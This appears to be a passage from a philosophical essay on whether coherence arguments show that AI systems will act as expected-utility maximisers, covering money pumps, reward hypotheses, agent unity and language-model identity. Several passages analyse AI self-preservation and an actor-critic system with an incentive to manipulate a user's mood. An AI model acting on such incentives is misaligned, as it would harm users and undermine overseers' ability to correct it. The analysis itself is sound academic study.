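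Bales explains the closest thing to a money pump for continuity. Suppose the system would rather finish the job and lose a penny (A⁻) than leave the job undone (B). It also prefers B to any lottery that risks C, so by transitivity it prefers A⁻ to any such lottery. It will therefore pay a penny to remove any risk of killing someone, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a trillion.

The system doesn't suffer a sure loss, although its spending looks extravagant. Unlike the pizza diner, who got nothing for his cent, the system gets a lower chance of C, which it regards as incomparably worse than losing a penny. If it had kept the penny, it might have ended up with C. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation". He takes the argument from Gustafsson's book and concludes that the exploitability premise of the coherence argument is false, or at least unsupported, because nobody has shown that violating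 continuity leads to a sure loss.

Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation too, though a defender could claim it will. A system that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer might give infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then accept a fixed loss to remove any chance of it. Such a system needn't be easy to cheat, because if a stranger promises it infinite value for £100, it still has to assess whether the stranger is lying and whether another use of the £100 has a better chance of producing infinite value.

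A modeller can also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. This is reasonable for an AI system choosing between delivery routes, where nothing has absolute priority. But it is a problem in an argument that an AI system would do *anything* for a large enough gain, because the assumption already excludes systems that wouldn't.

The defender could also drop continuity and use a weaker theorem. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity an agent's utilities can be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. The agent compares the first entries and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. For our system, the first entry could be the expected number of killings and the second the value of its work. Some proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown, examined in a later section, use priorities of this kind.

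### Absolute constraints under uncertainty

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to have absolute constraints. If a system concludes that killing millions of people would be best, it might be right, but its goals are much more likely to be wrong, so we should want a constraint to stop it. A constraint would also stop a system with the goal of maximising wellbeing from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Developers wouldn't have to prevent this by giving the system false beliefs about the value of those beings, which could distort its reasoning about other things.

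An absolute priority against killing is hard to apply because almost everything carries some risk. A system that minimizes expected killings first and uses value only to break ties would never drive to a shop, because staying at home is slightly less likely to kill a pedestrian. A system that avoids only *certain* killing would accept enormous risks of killing someone.

Barrington proposes that the system calculate the expected weight of its violations, round it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and choose by expected value among options whose rounded weights are equal. Suppose one killing has a weight of −1 and the unit is 0.1. A 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the system may drive. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people has an expected weight of −1,000, which doesn't round to zero. A rule that ignored all small probabilities would ignore both risks.

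Rounding brings back a violation of independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and he knows that exactly one chamber is loaded:

| | The next chamber is loaded (1%) | It is empty (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He would not pull the trigger if he knew the chamber was loaded, because no number of lives saved could justify killing Amber, or if he knew it was empty, because that would scare her for nothing. But he doesn't know, and he treats a 1% risk of killing her as zero. He therefore compares expected values and pulls the trigger if enough people would otherwise die.

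Small risks also accumulate. If a system rounds a 1% risk of killing someone to zero, it will ignore each of twenty such independent risks, even though together they carry about an 18% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once a system has taken some risks, which requires it to remember what it has done.

Engineers already use a simpler kind of constraint, in which a system maximises one quantity while keeping the expected amount of another within a limit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its expected number of accidents at or below 0.01 per day. The fast route delivers ten parcels with a 2% chance of an accident, and the slow route delivers five with no chance of one, so the robot chooses the slow route. Now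 suppose there is an even chance that snow will keep it in the depot whichever route it chooses. The fast route now has an expected 0.01 accidents and five parcels, and the slow route 2.5 parcels, so the robot plans to take the fast route if it doesn't snow, even though it would reject that route if there were no chance of snow.

Barrington denies that coherence arguments give AI systems a reason to discard their constraints. A money pump shows that an agent brings about a worse outcome than it could have, but an agent with duties doesn't judge its acts only by their outcomes. He also argues that developers needn't base rewards and penalties only on outcomes when training a system. They could penalise it for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. They could also train one module to propose actions and another to veto those that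 are too risky.

Any numerical penalty is finite, so a system trained on one might learn a very strong aversion instead of an absolute constraint. Both lead to the same refusals if everything else the system can gain adds up to less than the penalty. If the possible gains are unlimited, they can exceed the penalty, and an aversion no longer guarantees refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to expected utility theory. Barrington accepts that developers must specify the duties precisely, since a system forbidden to kill people might make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

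### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, developers express what they want as a reward, a number that the system receives at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Bowling and colleagues observe that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

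The sum is usually discounted, so that later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The standard kind of reward, called "Markov", depends only on the system's present state and the action it takes there.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a set of preferences over lotteries whose prizes are whole histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history *h* has a utility u(h). The axioms require any two options to be comparable, so *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals that leave some options incomparable.

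The four axioms don't guarantee that u(h) splits into Markov rewards. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Its effect is that putting a step *t* at the start of a history changes the utility in a fixed way:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

If two histories differ in value by 10 units and γ(t) = 0.9, adding *t* to the start of both reduces the difference to 9 units. A shared first step can shrink or remove the difference between two histories, but it can't reverse their ranking. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with discounts of this kind represents them.

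The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step. A fixed discount is a further assumption, and Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody has justified it for general use. His example is a walker who can follow any of three parallel paths along a cliff, jumping down from one to another but never climbing back. He gives the possible walks reasonable-looking utilities that no fixed discount can reproduce with the three paths as states. His own axioms allow the discount to depend on the state and action, and to exceed 1 for a while, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. They also require dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent's ranking of plans doesn't change once it has taken the first action.

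### Keeping a promise

Suppose a robot meets a customer in the morning and may or may not promise to deliver her parcel that day. At noon it is in the depot and can either deliver the parcel or do a more valuable job. We want it to deliver the parcel if it has promised to and do the other job if it hasn't.

If the state records only that the robot is in the depot at noon, no Markov reward expresses this goal. Let *d* be the reward for delivering the parcel and *j* the reward for the other job. We need *d* > *j* for the robot to keep its promise, but *j* > *d* for it to do the other job when it has promised nothing. A reward for making the promise in the morning doesn't help, because by noon the robot has received it whatever it does next. In terms of the fifth axiom, the morning's events reverse the ranking of the two possible afternoons.

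Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no matching Markov reward, whether we specify a task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies or ranking histories. For example, if the state records only a robot's position on a grid, no such reward makes the robot always move in the same direction while leaving it free to choose which one. They tested random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no matching reward, and lists with a matching reward became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

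We can solve the robot's problem by adding a memory of the promise to its state. Suppose delivering the parcel is worth 1, the other job is worth 3, and breaking a promise costs 5:

| State at noon | Deliver the parcel | Do the other job |
|---|---|---|
| In the depot, no promise | 1 | 3 |
| In the depot, promise made | 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The reward again depends only on the present state and action, but the present state now includes the relevant part of the past. The rewards still have to be chosen carefully. If we gave the robot 5 extra points for *keeping* a promise instead, promising and delivering would earn 6, and the robot would have a reason to make promises just to keep them.

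Memory can also make a system cautious. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose we score its policy by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2 and scores 1.5 − 3 · 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing 1 after a 0, and 0 after a 1, always gives a total of 1 and scores 1. The better policy requires the agent to remember the first reward, and once its state includes that reward, an ordinary reward function can produce the policy.

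With enough memory, the fifth axiom becomes unnecessary. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the whole history so far. These rewards always add up to the right total, but calculating them requires a complete record of the history, and a robot that never meets the same history twice has little to learn from. Even tracking ten promises, each either made or not, turns one state into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend more compact methods, such as reward machines, which track only the events that matter to the reward.

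Another option is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that don't involve chance, some combination of Markov rewards picks out that set. For our robot, one total could add a point for promising and subtract a point for delivering, while a second does the opposite. If we ignore discounting and require that neither total fall below zero, the robot must either promise and deliver or do neither. The rewards need no memory, though the robot still has to remember what it said. But Bowling and colleagues note that this extra expressive power means violating at least one of the axioms.

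Adding the promise to the state works because we knew in advance that promises mattered. A developer who leaves a relevant part of the past out of the state may not notice during training if the cases where it matters never come up. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that a task can have a matching reward in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. A reward that expresses a task perfectly in a simulator may therefore fail to express it where the system will be used.

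## Whether the agent is a single, lasting self

The pizza diner lost a cent because the same man made all three trades. If three strangers had each made one of them, each would have come out ahead by his own standards, with a slice he liked better than the one he brought. A money pump requires a single agent that makes every trade and bears the result. The expected-utility model assumes such an agent. It assigns one utility function to one chooser without specifying what makes the chooser the same agent over time, what unites its parts, or what separates it from the rest of the world. We need to ask these questions about a language model that runs as thousands of copies at once, though we rarely need to ask them about a person.

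### Choosing in stages

The sequential argument for independence tries to show that an agent that makes the Allais choices will do worse than it could have when its decisions are spread over time. Take the risk-weighted agent from the last section, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 10 and 11 for $0, $2,400 and $2,500. Suppose the draw of one of the 100 tickets happens in two stages:

1. Someone announces whether the ticket is among 35 to 100. If it is, the agent gets $2,400 and the game is over.
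2. If it isn't, the agent chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing on ticket 1.

Before the announcement, a plan to take the certain money amounts to L₂, worth 10 to the agent, and a plan to gamble amounts to L₁, worth 9.91. Once the agent reaches the choice, the gamble has a 33/34 chance of winning and is worth (33/34)² · 11, or about 10.36, so the agent now prefers to gamble. It does so even though it knew all along that it would have to choose only if the ticket was among the first 34. The preference changes because the agent's weighting reduces a 33% chance of the larger prize to 0.11, but a 97% chance only to 0.94.

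Suppose that before the announcement the agent can also pay a fee that makes gambling impossible and lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.05. What it does depends on how it treats its own later choices:

| Way of choosing | Before the announcement | At the choice | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: adopts the plan that looks best, then thinks again at each step | Plans to take $2,400, pays nothing | Gambles | 9.91 |
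| Sophisticated: predicts its later choices and takes them as given | Pays the fee | Can only take $2,400 | 9.95 |
| Resolute: makes a plan and keeps to it | Plans to take $2,400, pays nothing | Takes $2,400 | 10 |

The sophisticated agent suffers a sure loss. It gets $2,400 minus the fee whichever ticket comes up, when it could have had the full $2,400 by paying nothing and turning down the gamble. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers this the most promising way to argue that violating independence is irrational. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities has no reason to pay the fee, because it prefers the gamble both before the announcement (10.23 against 10) and after it (10.68 against 10).

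The resolute agent also avoids the loss, and it keeps its preferences. Whether it chooses rationally depends on a premise in an argument Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond requires an agent to choose, at every point, whatever it prefers among the options still open. He also requires that splitting a decision into stages not change the result. Given some technical assumptions, only expected-utility maximisers meet both requirements. Under the first, our agent must ignore the $2,400 it would have received on tickets 35 to 100, because that can no longer happen. Gustafsson also uses this requirement, called decision-tree separability, in his defence of completeness. Edward McClennen rejected it in 1990, arguing that an agent can rationally keep to a plan it would not adopt afresh.

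On the reading in Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), McClennen holds that an agent's later self should follow a plan when it is a reasonable compromise that benefits every self involved. McClennen didn't think that a plan binds the later self just because the earlier self made it. In our example, the self that makes the final choice would most like to gamble, but it is still better off with the full $2,400 than if its earlier self had expected it to gamble and paid the fee.

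According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, the sequential argument fails whichever side is right about this. Instrumental rationality means pursuing one's ends well, so what is rational depends on the agent's ends. Suppose the agent cares about gambles for their own sake. If its preferences among the gambles still open are what count, it is right to gamble when it reaches the choice. If its preferences among the gambles as they stood at the outset are what count, it is right to take the certain money. Each standard supports only one of Hammond's requirements. Now suppose the agent cares only about outcomes, and its attitudes to gambles are just ways of getting good ones. Then paying the fee and abandoning the plan are both mistakes, but the agent can avoid them without adopting independence.

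If we treat gambles as ends, we cannot call it irrational for someone with a strong enough taste for certainty to choose a guaranteed prize over a gamble that would pay more on every ticket. Anyone who wants even weak rules for choice under uncertainty therefore has a reason to say that only outcomes count, and resolute choice is then a legitimate response.

Rabinowicz concludes more generally that an agent that can do logic and mathematics and prefers being better off can be exploited only if it makes its decisions one by one instead of together. The sophisticated agent shows that foresight alone does not prevent exploitation. The axioms are therefore conditional advice for agents that will decide one by one. He thinks the advice has most force for decisions spread over time, since planning them together is difficult and an agent's self-control may not reach far enough into the future. Isaac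 Levi held the opposite view, that only exploitation through simultaneous offers shows anything about rationality.

Keeping to a plan may be easier for a program than for a person, because developers can have the program store the plan and check each action against it. Pressure to avoid losses could therefore produce AI systems that satisfy independence or resolute systems that violate it. To tell which kind we have, we could offer a system the choice between $2,400 and the gamble twice, once on its own and once at the end of the two-stage draw. A resolute system with our agent's preferences would gamble the first time and take the money the second. An observer who knew its utilities but not its plan would mispredict the second choice.

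### Past and future selves

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the agent that pays the fee is the one that would have gambled. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) questions whether this matters. It uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a fervent leftist who knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. The young man wants to sign regardless of what his older self will do, and the older man will want to give regardless of what his younger self did. The two gifts cancel out, and both men would rather have kept the money.

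Hedden points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, with the young man and the old man as the prisoners. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. We don't usually call two prisoners irrational for betraying each other, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't call two stages of one life irrational for it either. He argues that an agent's options at a given time are only the decisions it can make then. If the young man can't control what he will do at sixty, he can't choose or refuse the pair of gifts, so the pair can't be an irrational choice. If he can bind himself, he should sign the contract to rule out the later gift.

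Hedden says the same about cyclic preferences and violations of independence. He argues that a bad series of trades doesn't prove such preferences irrational, though he doesn't claim that they are rational. He also observes that philosophers apply the argument selectively. They often condemn cyclic preferences for leading to losses over time, but they rarely condemn changes of mind, which can lead to the same kind of loss.

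Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends a similar view of belief. On this view, what a person ought to believe depends on her state of mind at that moment, and she need not defer to her past beliefs any more than to other people's, except insofar as they affect her present evidence. Suppose a machine scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates of her in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But if we know what evidence each duplicate has, we can work out what each ought to believe without settling that question.

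The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives unity a much larger role, arguing that a person must be one agent in order to act at all. A person has only one body, so if part of her wants to leave and part wants to stay, she has to resolve the conflict before she can do either. Most of what she does also takes time, so she has to rely on her later self to finish what she starts. Hedden counts Korsgaard among the philosophers who think that rationality and agency depend on forming intentions that guide one's later actions. Someone who agrees with Korsgaard could blame the nobleman's inability to bind himself rather than his preferences.

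A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews supports the case for unity with the example of finishing a degree, which takes years and requires a stable commitment to a subject. But a series of momentary selves could finish a degree too. Ferrero (2014) notes that someone whose reasons for doing something stay the same will form the same intention each time she considers them, without needing a separate requirement to be stable. The nobleman's plans fail because his reasons change.

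Hedden's argument weakens the claim that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms, but it has less effect on forecasts of how AI systems will behave. Suppose developers train a system on month-long projects and score it by the money left at the end. Training will discourage a series of decisions that wastes money, whether we think of the system as one lasting agent or a succession of brief, cooperating ones. If the developers instead score each day's work separately, training will do little to stop Tuesday's decisions from undoing Monday's. To predict how unified a system will be over time, we need to know how long a period each score covers.

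### Consistent parts and an inconsistent whole

An agent may also be divided at a single moment. Suppose three directors run a company by majority vote, and each has a consistent ranking of three strategies:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Expand | Hold | Sell |
| Ben | Hold | Sell | Expand |
| Cal | Sell | Expand | Hold |

Ann and Cal prefer expanding to holding, Ann and Ben prefer holding to selling, and Ben and Cal prefer selling to expanding. The majority's preferences form a cycle. A consultant who charges a small fee for each change of strategy could move the company from holding to expanding, then to selling, then back to holding, winning every vote two to one. Unlike the three strangers with their pizza, all three directors would lose, because the company would be back at its original strategy with less money.

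The directors could stop this by agreeing never to return to a strategy they have rejected, but the order of the votes would then decide the result. If they first compare expanding with holding, expanding wins and then loses to selling. If they first compare holding with selling, holding wins and then loses to expanding. The company would behave consistently enough to avoid the consultant's fees, but its final strategy would mostly reflect who set the agenda, so it would be poor evidence of the company's goals.

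Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, treats unity of purpose as a second dimension of agency, alongside the ability to represent a goal and calculate how to reach it. The coherence mechanisms described earlier provide this unity. Without it, a system may achieve none of its goals, however well it calculates at each moment. Shea thinks engineers who want to build agents will have to supply this unity through the system's design or training.

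His claim is about what it takes to be an agent, so it doesn't predict that AI systems will have much unity. But it does affect what a developer should conclude from finding a goal inside a system. Although our company contains three people with clear goals, a model of any one of them would predict the company's behaviour badly.

Richard Ngo has proposed treating agents as coalitions. Subagents were used earlier to represent preferential gaps, but Ngo is interested in what holds them together. In his model, an agent's parts have their own goals and cooperate because they have reason to accept the procedure by which they make joint decisions. The obvious procedure, maximising the sum of the parts' utilities, would make the whole an expected-utility maximiser. But if the directors chose the strategy with the highest total of *reported* utilities, Ann could get her way by claiming that expanding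 was worth a million to her. A lasting coalition needs a procedure that doesn't reward such exaggeration, and that procedure may not maximise any fixed sum. The coalition's goals may also change when its parts gain or lose influence, even if no part's own goals change.

### When a group counts as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical test for whether a group is an agent. They are concerned that simple AI systems might accidentally combine into a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. Their test compares a causal model that represents every member with a simpler one that replaces the group with a single agent. The simpler model has to predict the same results as the detailed one, including after an intervention such as changing what a member wants.

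In both models, a component counts as an agent with a particular utility function if its response is the best one by that function, however the other components are set up. Everything therefore counts as an agent with a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, which is the triviality problem of the twitching robot again. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members' policies responds to changes elsewhere, provided the simpler model keeps distinct everything the group's behaviour directly depends on.

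They apply the test to a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward each will earn. The actor tries to maximise the critic's prediction, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither tries to maximise the reward itself. Suppose the reward is the time a person spends scrolling through an app. A standard method for finding incentives, applied to the parts separately, suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the person's mood. But the whole system behaves as though it were maximising scrolling time, and it would manipulate her mood if that increased scrolling. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a single decision, that a model with one reward-maximising agent accurately summarises the two-part system. A safety check that examined only the parts would miss the incentive to manipulate.

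Their other example is a simulation of five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted to pollute and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with a simple utility function. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original result:

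| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the effect of their votes on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median of the votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The same citizens form something close to a single agent under the first two rules but not under the third. Part of the third rule's large error must come from the lottery, because no fixed prediction could match its random outcomes. The simulation is also deliberately simple, and the country's utility function has the same form as the citizens', which may not be possible for real groups. But the method can measure whether a group is an agent, at least for a given set of interventions, and it could be used on groups of AI systems.

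### Where the agent ends

The expected-utility formula takes an action as an input and returns a value, as though the agent were outside the world and operating it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, a robot inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so both she and other things can alter her thinking.

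Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". The best-known mathematical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers.

The separation matters even for an easy choice, such as one between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Emmy should ask what would happen if she took each. But if she knows her own program well enough to be sure that she will take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is zero. The usual calculation of the value of taking the $5 divides by that probability, which gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that searches for proofs about the results of its actions, and that takes the $5 after proving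 that taking the $10 would get it nothing. The proof is valid because the program does not take the $10, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything.

The separation is a harmless idealisation for a chess program, whose computer is not on the board. It is a substantive commitment when a conclusion concerns a system that can read its own code, change it or meet copies of itself. Suppose two copies of a system, running the same program on the same inputs, can each share a processor or grab it, with these benefits for the copy that chooses:

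| | The other copy shares | The other copy grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 0 |
| Grab | 5 | 1 |

If a copy thinks it controls only its own action, it should grab, because grabbing gets it 5 instead of 3 if the other copy shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other copy grabs. If it thinks it is deciding for both, it should share, because each copy gets 3 if both share and only 1 if both grab. The copy's utility function is the same in both cases, so the answer depends, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, on where it draws the boundary around "yourself".

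Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency is "frame-dependent", meaning that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, which includes a choice of where its boundary lies. A thermostat might count as an agent that keeps a room warm, or as a tool in a larger system that includes the person who sets the dial. *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* also allows for many ways of counting agents. It is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its opposite, but not for two agents to disagree, so we need to know how many agents there are before we can criticise anyone for inconsistency. The paper rejects several criteria for counting them and concludes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought, and that our purposes determine which are worth attending to.

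Many frames are available, but a forecaster can still have evidence for choosing one. In the pollution simulation, treating a country as an agent greatly improved the predictions under two voting rules and made them worse under the third.

### What has the preferences in a language model

Several things could count as the agent in the case of a language model. Suppose a trading company runs two copies of one model in separate conversations, and each copy makes one of the two rain bets from the Dutch book example. One pays 60 cents to bet on rain, the other pays 60 cents to bet against it, and the company is sure to lose 20 cents. Whether the model has been exploited depends on what we take the model to be, for example a single copy or both copies together.

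If each conversation is an agent, neither was exploited, because each made a bet it might win. This fits Hedden's view of the duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco, since each conversation has its own evidence and may have no access to the other's. Chalmers also favours something close to the conversation. In 2025 he argued that what people talk to when they use a language model is better understood as a thread of connected processing than as the whole model or a particular piece of hardware.

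Another candidate for the agent is the weights, the numbers that training leaves in the network. Developers train and keep them, and they last from one conversation to the next. But they do nothing until a computer runs them, and the same weights can produce opposite choices under different instructions. If one copy is told to play a reckless gambler and another a cautious banker, it may be more accurate to ascribe the preferences to the two characters than to the weights. A character could also outlast the weights, if developers trained a new model to behave the same way.

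Finally, the agent could be the group of copies that share the company's account. The group bears the loss of 20 cents, so it is the best candidate for having been exploited. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares the situation to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah whose trunks look like separate trees but grow from one root system, so it is correct to count either many trunks or one root system.

The prediction that an agent will try to preserve itself means different things depending on what the agent counts as itself. If it cares only about finishing its present conversation, it has no reason to mind if someone deletes its weights next week. If it cares only about its weights, it has no reason to keep a particular conversation going. If it identifies with its character, it might accept replacement by a new model with the same personality.

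Korsgaard's argument for unity doesn't easily apply to copies of an AI agent. A person has to resolve her conflicts because she has one body, but a thousand copies can act on a thousand different decisions at once. Copies face similar pressure to agree only when they share something they can't all use as they like, such as a budget or a set of files. For example, copies editing the same program have to agree on what it should do for it to run.

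### What could supply the unity

A defender of the model can reply that copies don't need to be one self if they all want the same thing. In the processor example, suppose each copy cares about the total benefit to both. If the other copy shares, sharing gives a total of 6 and grabbing gives 5. If the other copy grabs, sharing gives 5 and grabbing gives 2. Sharing is therefore best whatever the other copy does, and whether each copy counts the other as part of itself no longer affects the choice. A group of copies with such a goal could act much like one expected-utility maximiser, as long as they could coordinate.

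Having the same weights doesn't guarantee a shared goal in this sense. If training gives every copy the goal "*I* should get a high score", the copies have the same psychology but conflicting aims, like two people who each want the last ticket. Training could produce either kind of goal, because developers can score each conversation separately, which rewards a copy for its own results, or give a team of copies a joint score, which rewards each copy for the team's results. The defender's reply is therefore plausible for systems trained in teams but needs more evidence for systems trained alone.

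Researchers could look for that evidence by giving a copy the chance to sacrifice some of its own score to help another copy with an unrelated task. If it does so only when told that the two scores count together, its goal is probably its own score. They could also split a series of losing trades across several conversations, first without a shared memory and then with one. If the losses stop once the copies can see each other's trades, the group is beginning to act as one agent. If the losses continue, the copy in each conversation is probably acting only for itself. Jørgensen and colleagues supply a stricter version of this test, which changes what one copy is rewarded for and checks whether a single utility function for the group predicts how all the copies respond.

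To test whether a preference belongs to the weights or to the character, researchers could give a model the same choices while it plays many characters. The results may well be mixed. The model might refuse to help with a poisoning whether it is playing the banker or the gambler, which would be a reason to ascribe that preference to the weights, but its attitude to a risky bet might change with the role. In that case no single utility function would belong to the model as a whole, and a forecaster would need to know which character it was playing before predicting how it would bet.

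## Reasons, plans and norms that preferences may leave out

A cautious banker might turn down a bet because she is afraid of losing, because she has set the money aside for a house, or because her bank forbids its staff to gamble. The expected-utility model represents each refusal the same way, by assigning the bet a lower expected utility than keeping the money. But if the bank drops its rule, she is likely to start gambling only if the rule was her reason for refusing. Some philosophers argue that plans and rules guide people in ways that desires can't explain. If they are right, knowing what an agent has preferred so far may not be enough to predict what it will do next.

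### Ends as given

Hume thought that reason serves desires and can't criticise them. Modern Humeans explain every action by a desire, which supplies an end, and a belief about how to reach it. Someone who wants coffee and believes the café is open walks to the café. If she learns that it is closed, she looks for coffee somewhere else. The expected-utility formula seems to express the same view in numbers, with utilities for desires and probabilities for beliefs.

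The expected-utility formula doesn't require Hume's view, however. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any preferences that obey its axioms, including those an agent formed by weighing duties or following custom. But people who use the model to make forecasts often do adopt it. When Omohundro predicts that AI systems will protect their utility functions, he assumes that a system's ends are fixed starting points, and that nothing it learns could give it a reason to revise them. The axioms don't imply this, since a system that treated its ends as open to argument could satisfy every axiom at every moment and still let people change its goals.

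### Four choices that desires may not explain

Amartya Sen objected to a narrow version of the picture, in which people want only their own welfare. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) considers someone who learns that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes her sick and she acts for that reason, she acts from sympathy. If it makes her no worse off, but she thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she acts from what Sen calls commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list Sen's three kinds of motivation as self-interest, sympathy and commitment. We could tell sympathy from commitment by offering her a pill that makes her forget what she has learned. If she acts from sympathy, the pill would relieve her distress just as effectively as ending the torture would, but it would be useless to her if she acts from commitment.

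Sen's example is a problem for economists who equate utility with personal welfare, but not for the expected-utility model, because a utility function can assign value to ending torture whether or not the agent feels better. But according to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen also thinks that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, only one of which is the person's own welfare. His prisoner who keeps silent because of a code may not have wanted the result of silence more than the result of talking.

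Michael Bratman's objection concerns plans. *Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass* discusses choices in which someone can have only one of two options, prefers neither, and would rather have either than nothing. Suppose a driver likes the coast road and the inland road to the airport equally. She settles on the coast road the night before, then arranges to collect a friend who lives along it and stops thinking about the inland road. Her decision shapes what she does next, even though her desires didn't favour the coast road.

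In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argues that intention is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. Intentions control what people do, tend to persist, and serve as starting points for further reasoning. Bratman (1987) treats them as parts of larger, incomplete plans. People need such plans because thinking takes time and they have to coordinate with each other and with their later selves.

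Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* defends the Humean view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. A Humean can also point out that once the friend is waiting, the driver has an ordinary reason to take the coast road. Even before that, replanning takes time. If it would take two minutes and the inland road would save her only one, she does better to stick with the coast road.

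But a forecaster still needs to know that she has made a decision. If she now refuses the slightly faster inland road, she appears to have a preferential gap, even though she would have taken that road if we had offered it before she decided. Someone using the small-improvement test can therefore mistake a settled plan for a gap.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways. They love their friends, respect strangers and use tools, and an action can be wrong because it expresses the wrong attitude. Her view makes sense of a woman who decides as follows about a friend's funeral:

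| | Money at the start | If she goes | If she stays | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flight costs $500 | $1,500 | Funeral, $1,000 | No funeral, $1,500 | Stays |
| The flight is free, but a colleague offers her $500 to stay and work | $1,000 | Funeral, $1,000 | No funeral, $1,500 | Goes |

The final results are the same in both rows, so no utility function that depends only on money and attendance produces both choices. Anderson could explain them by saying that the woman may decide she can't afford the flight, but accepting payment to miss the funeral would treat the friendship as something for sale. Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, complains that economists use the single concept of preference to explain behaviour, measure welfare and define rationality. The woman chose to refuse the $500, but it would be rash to conclude from her choice that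 she is better off.

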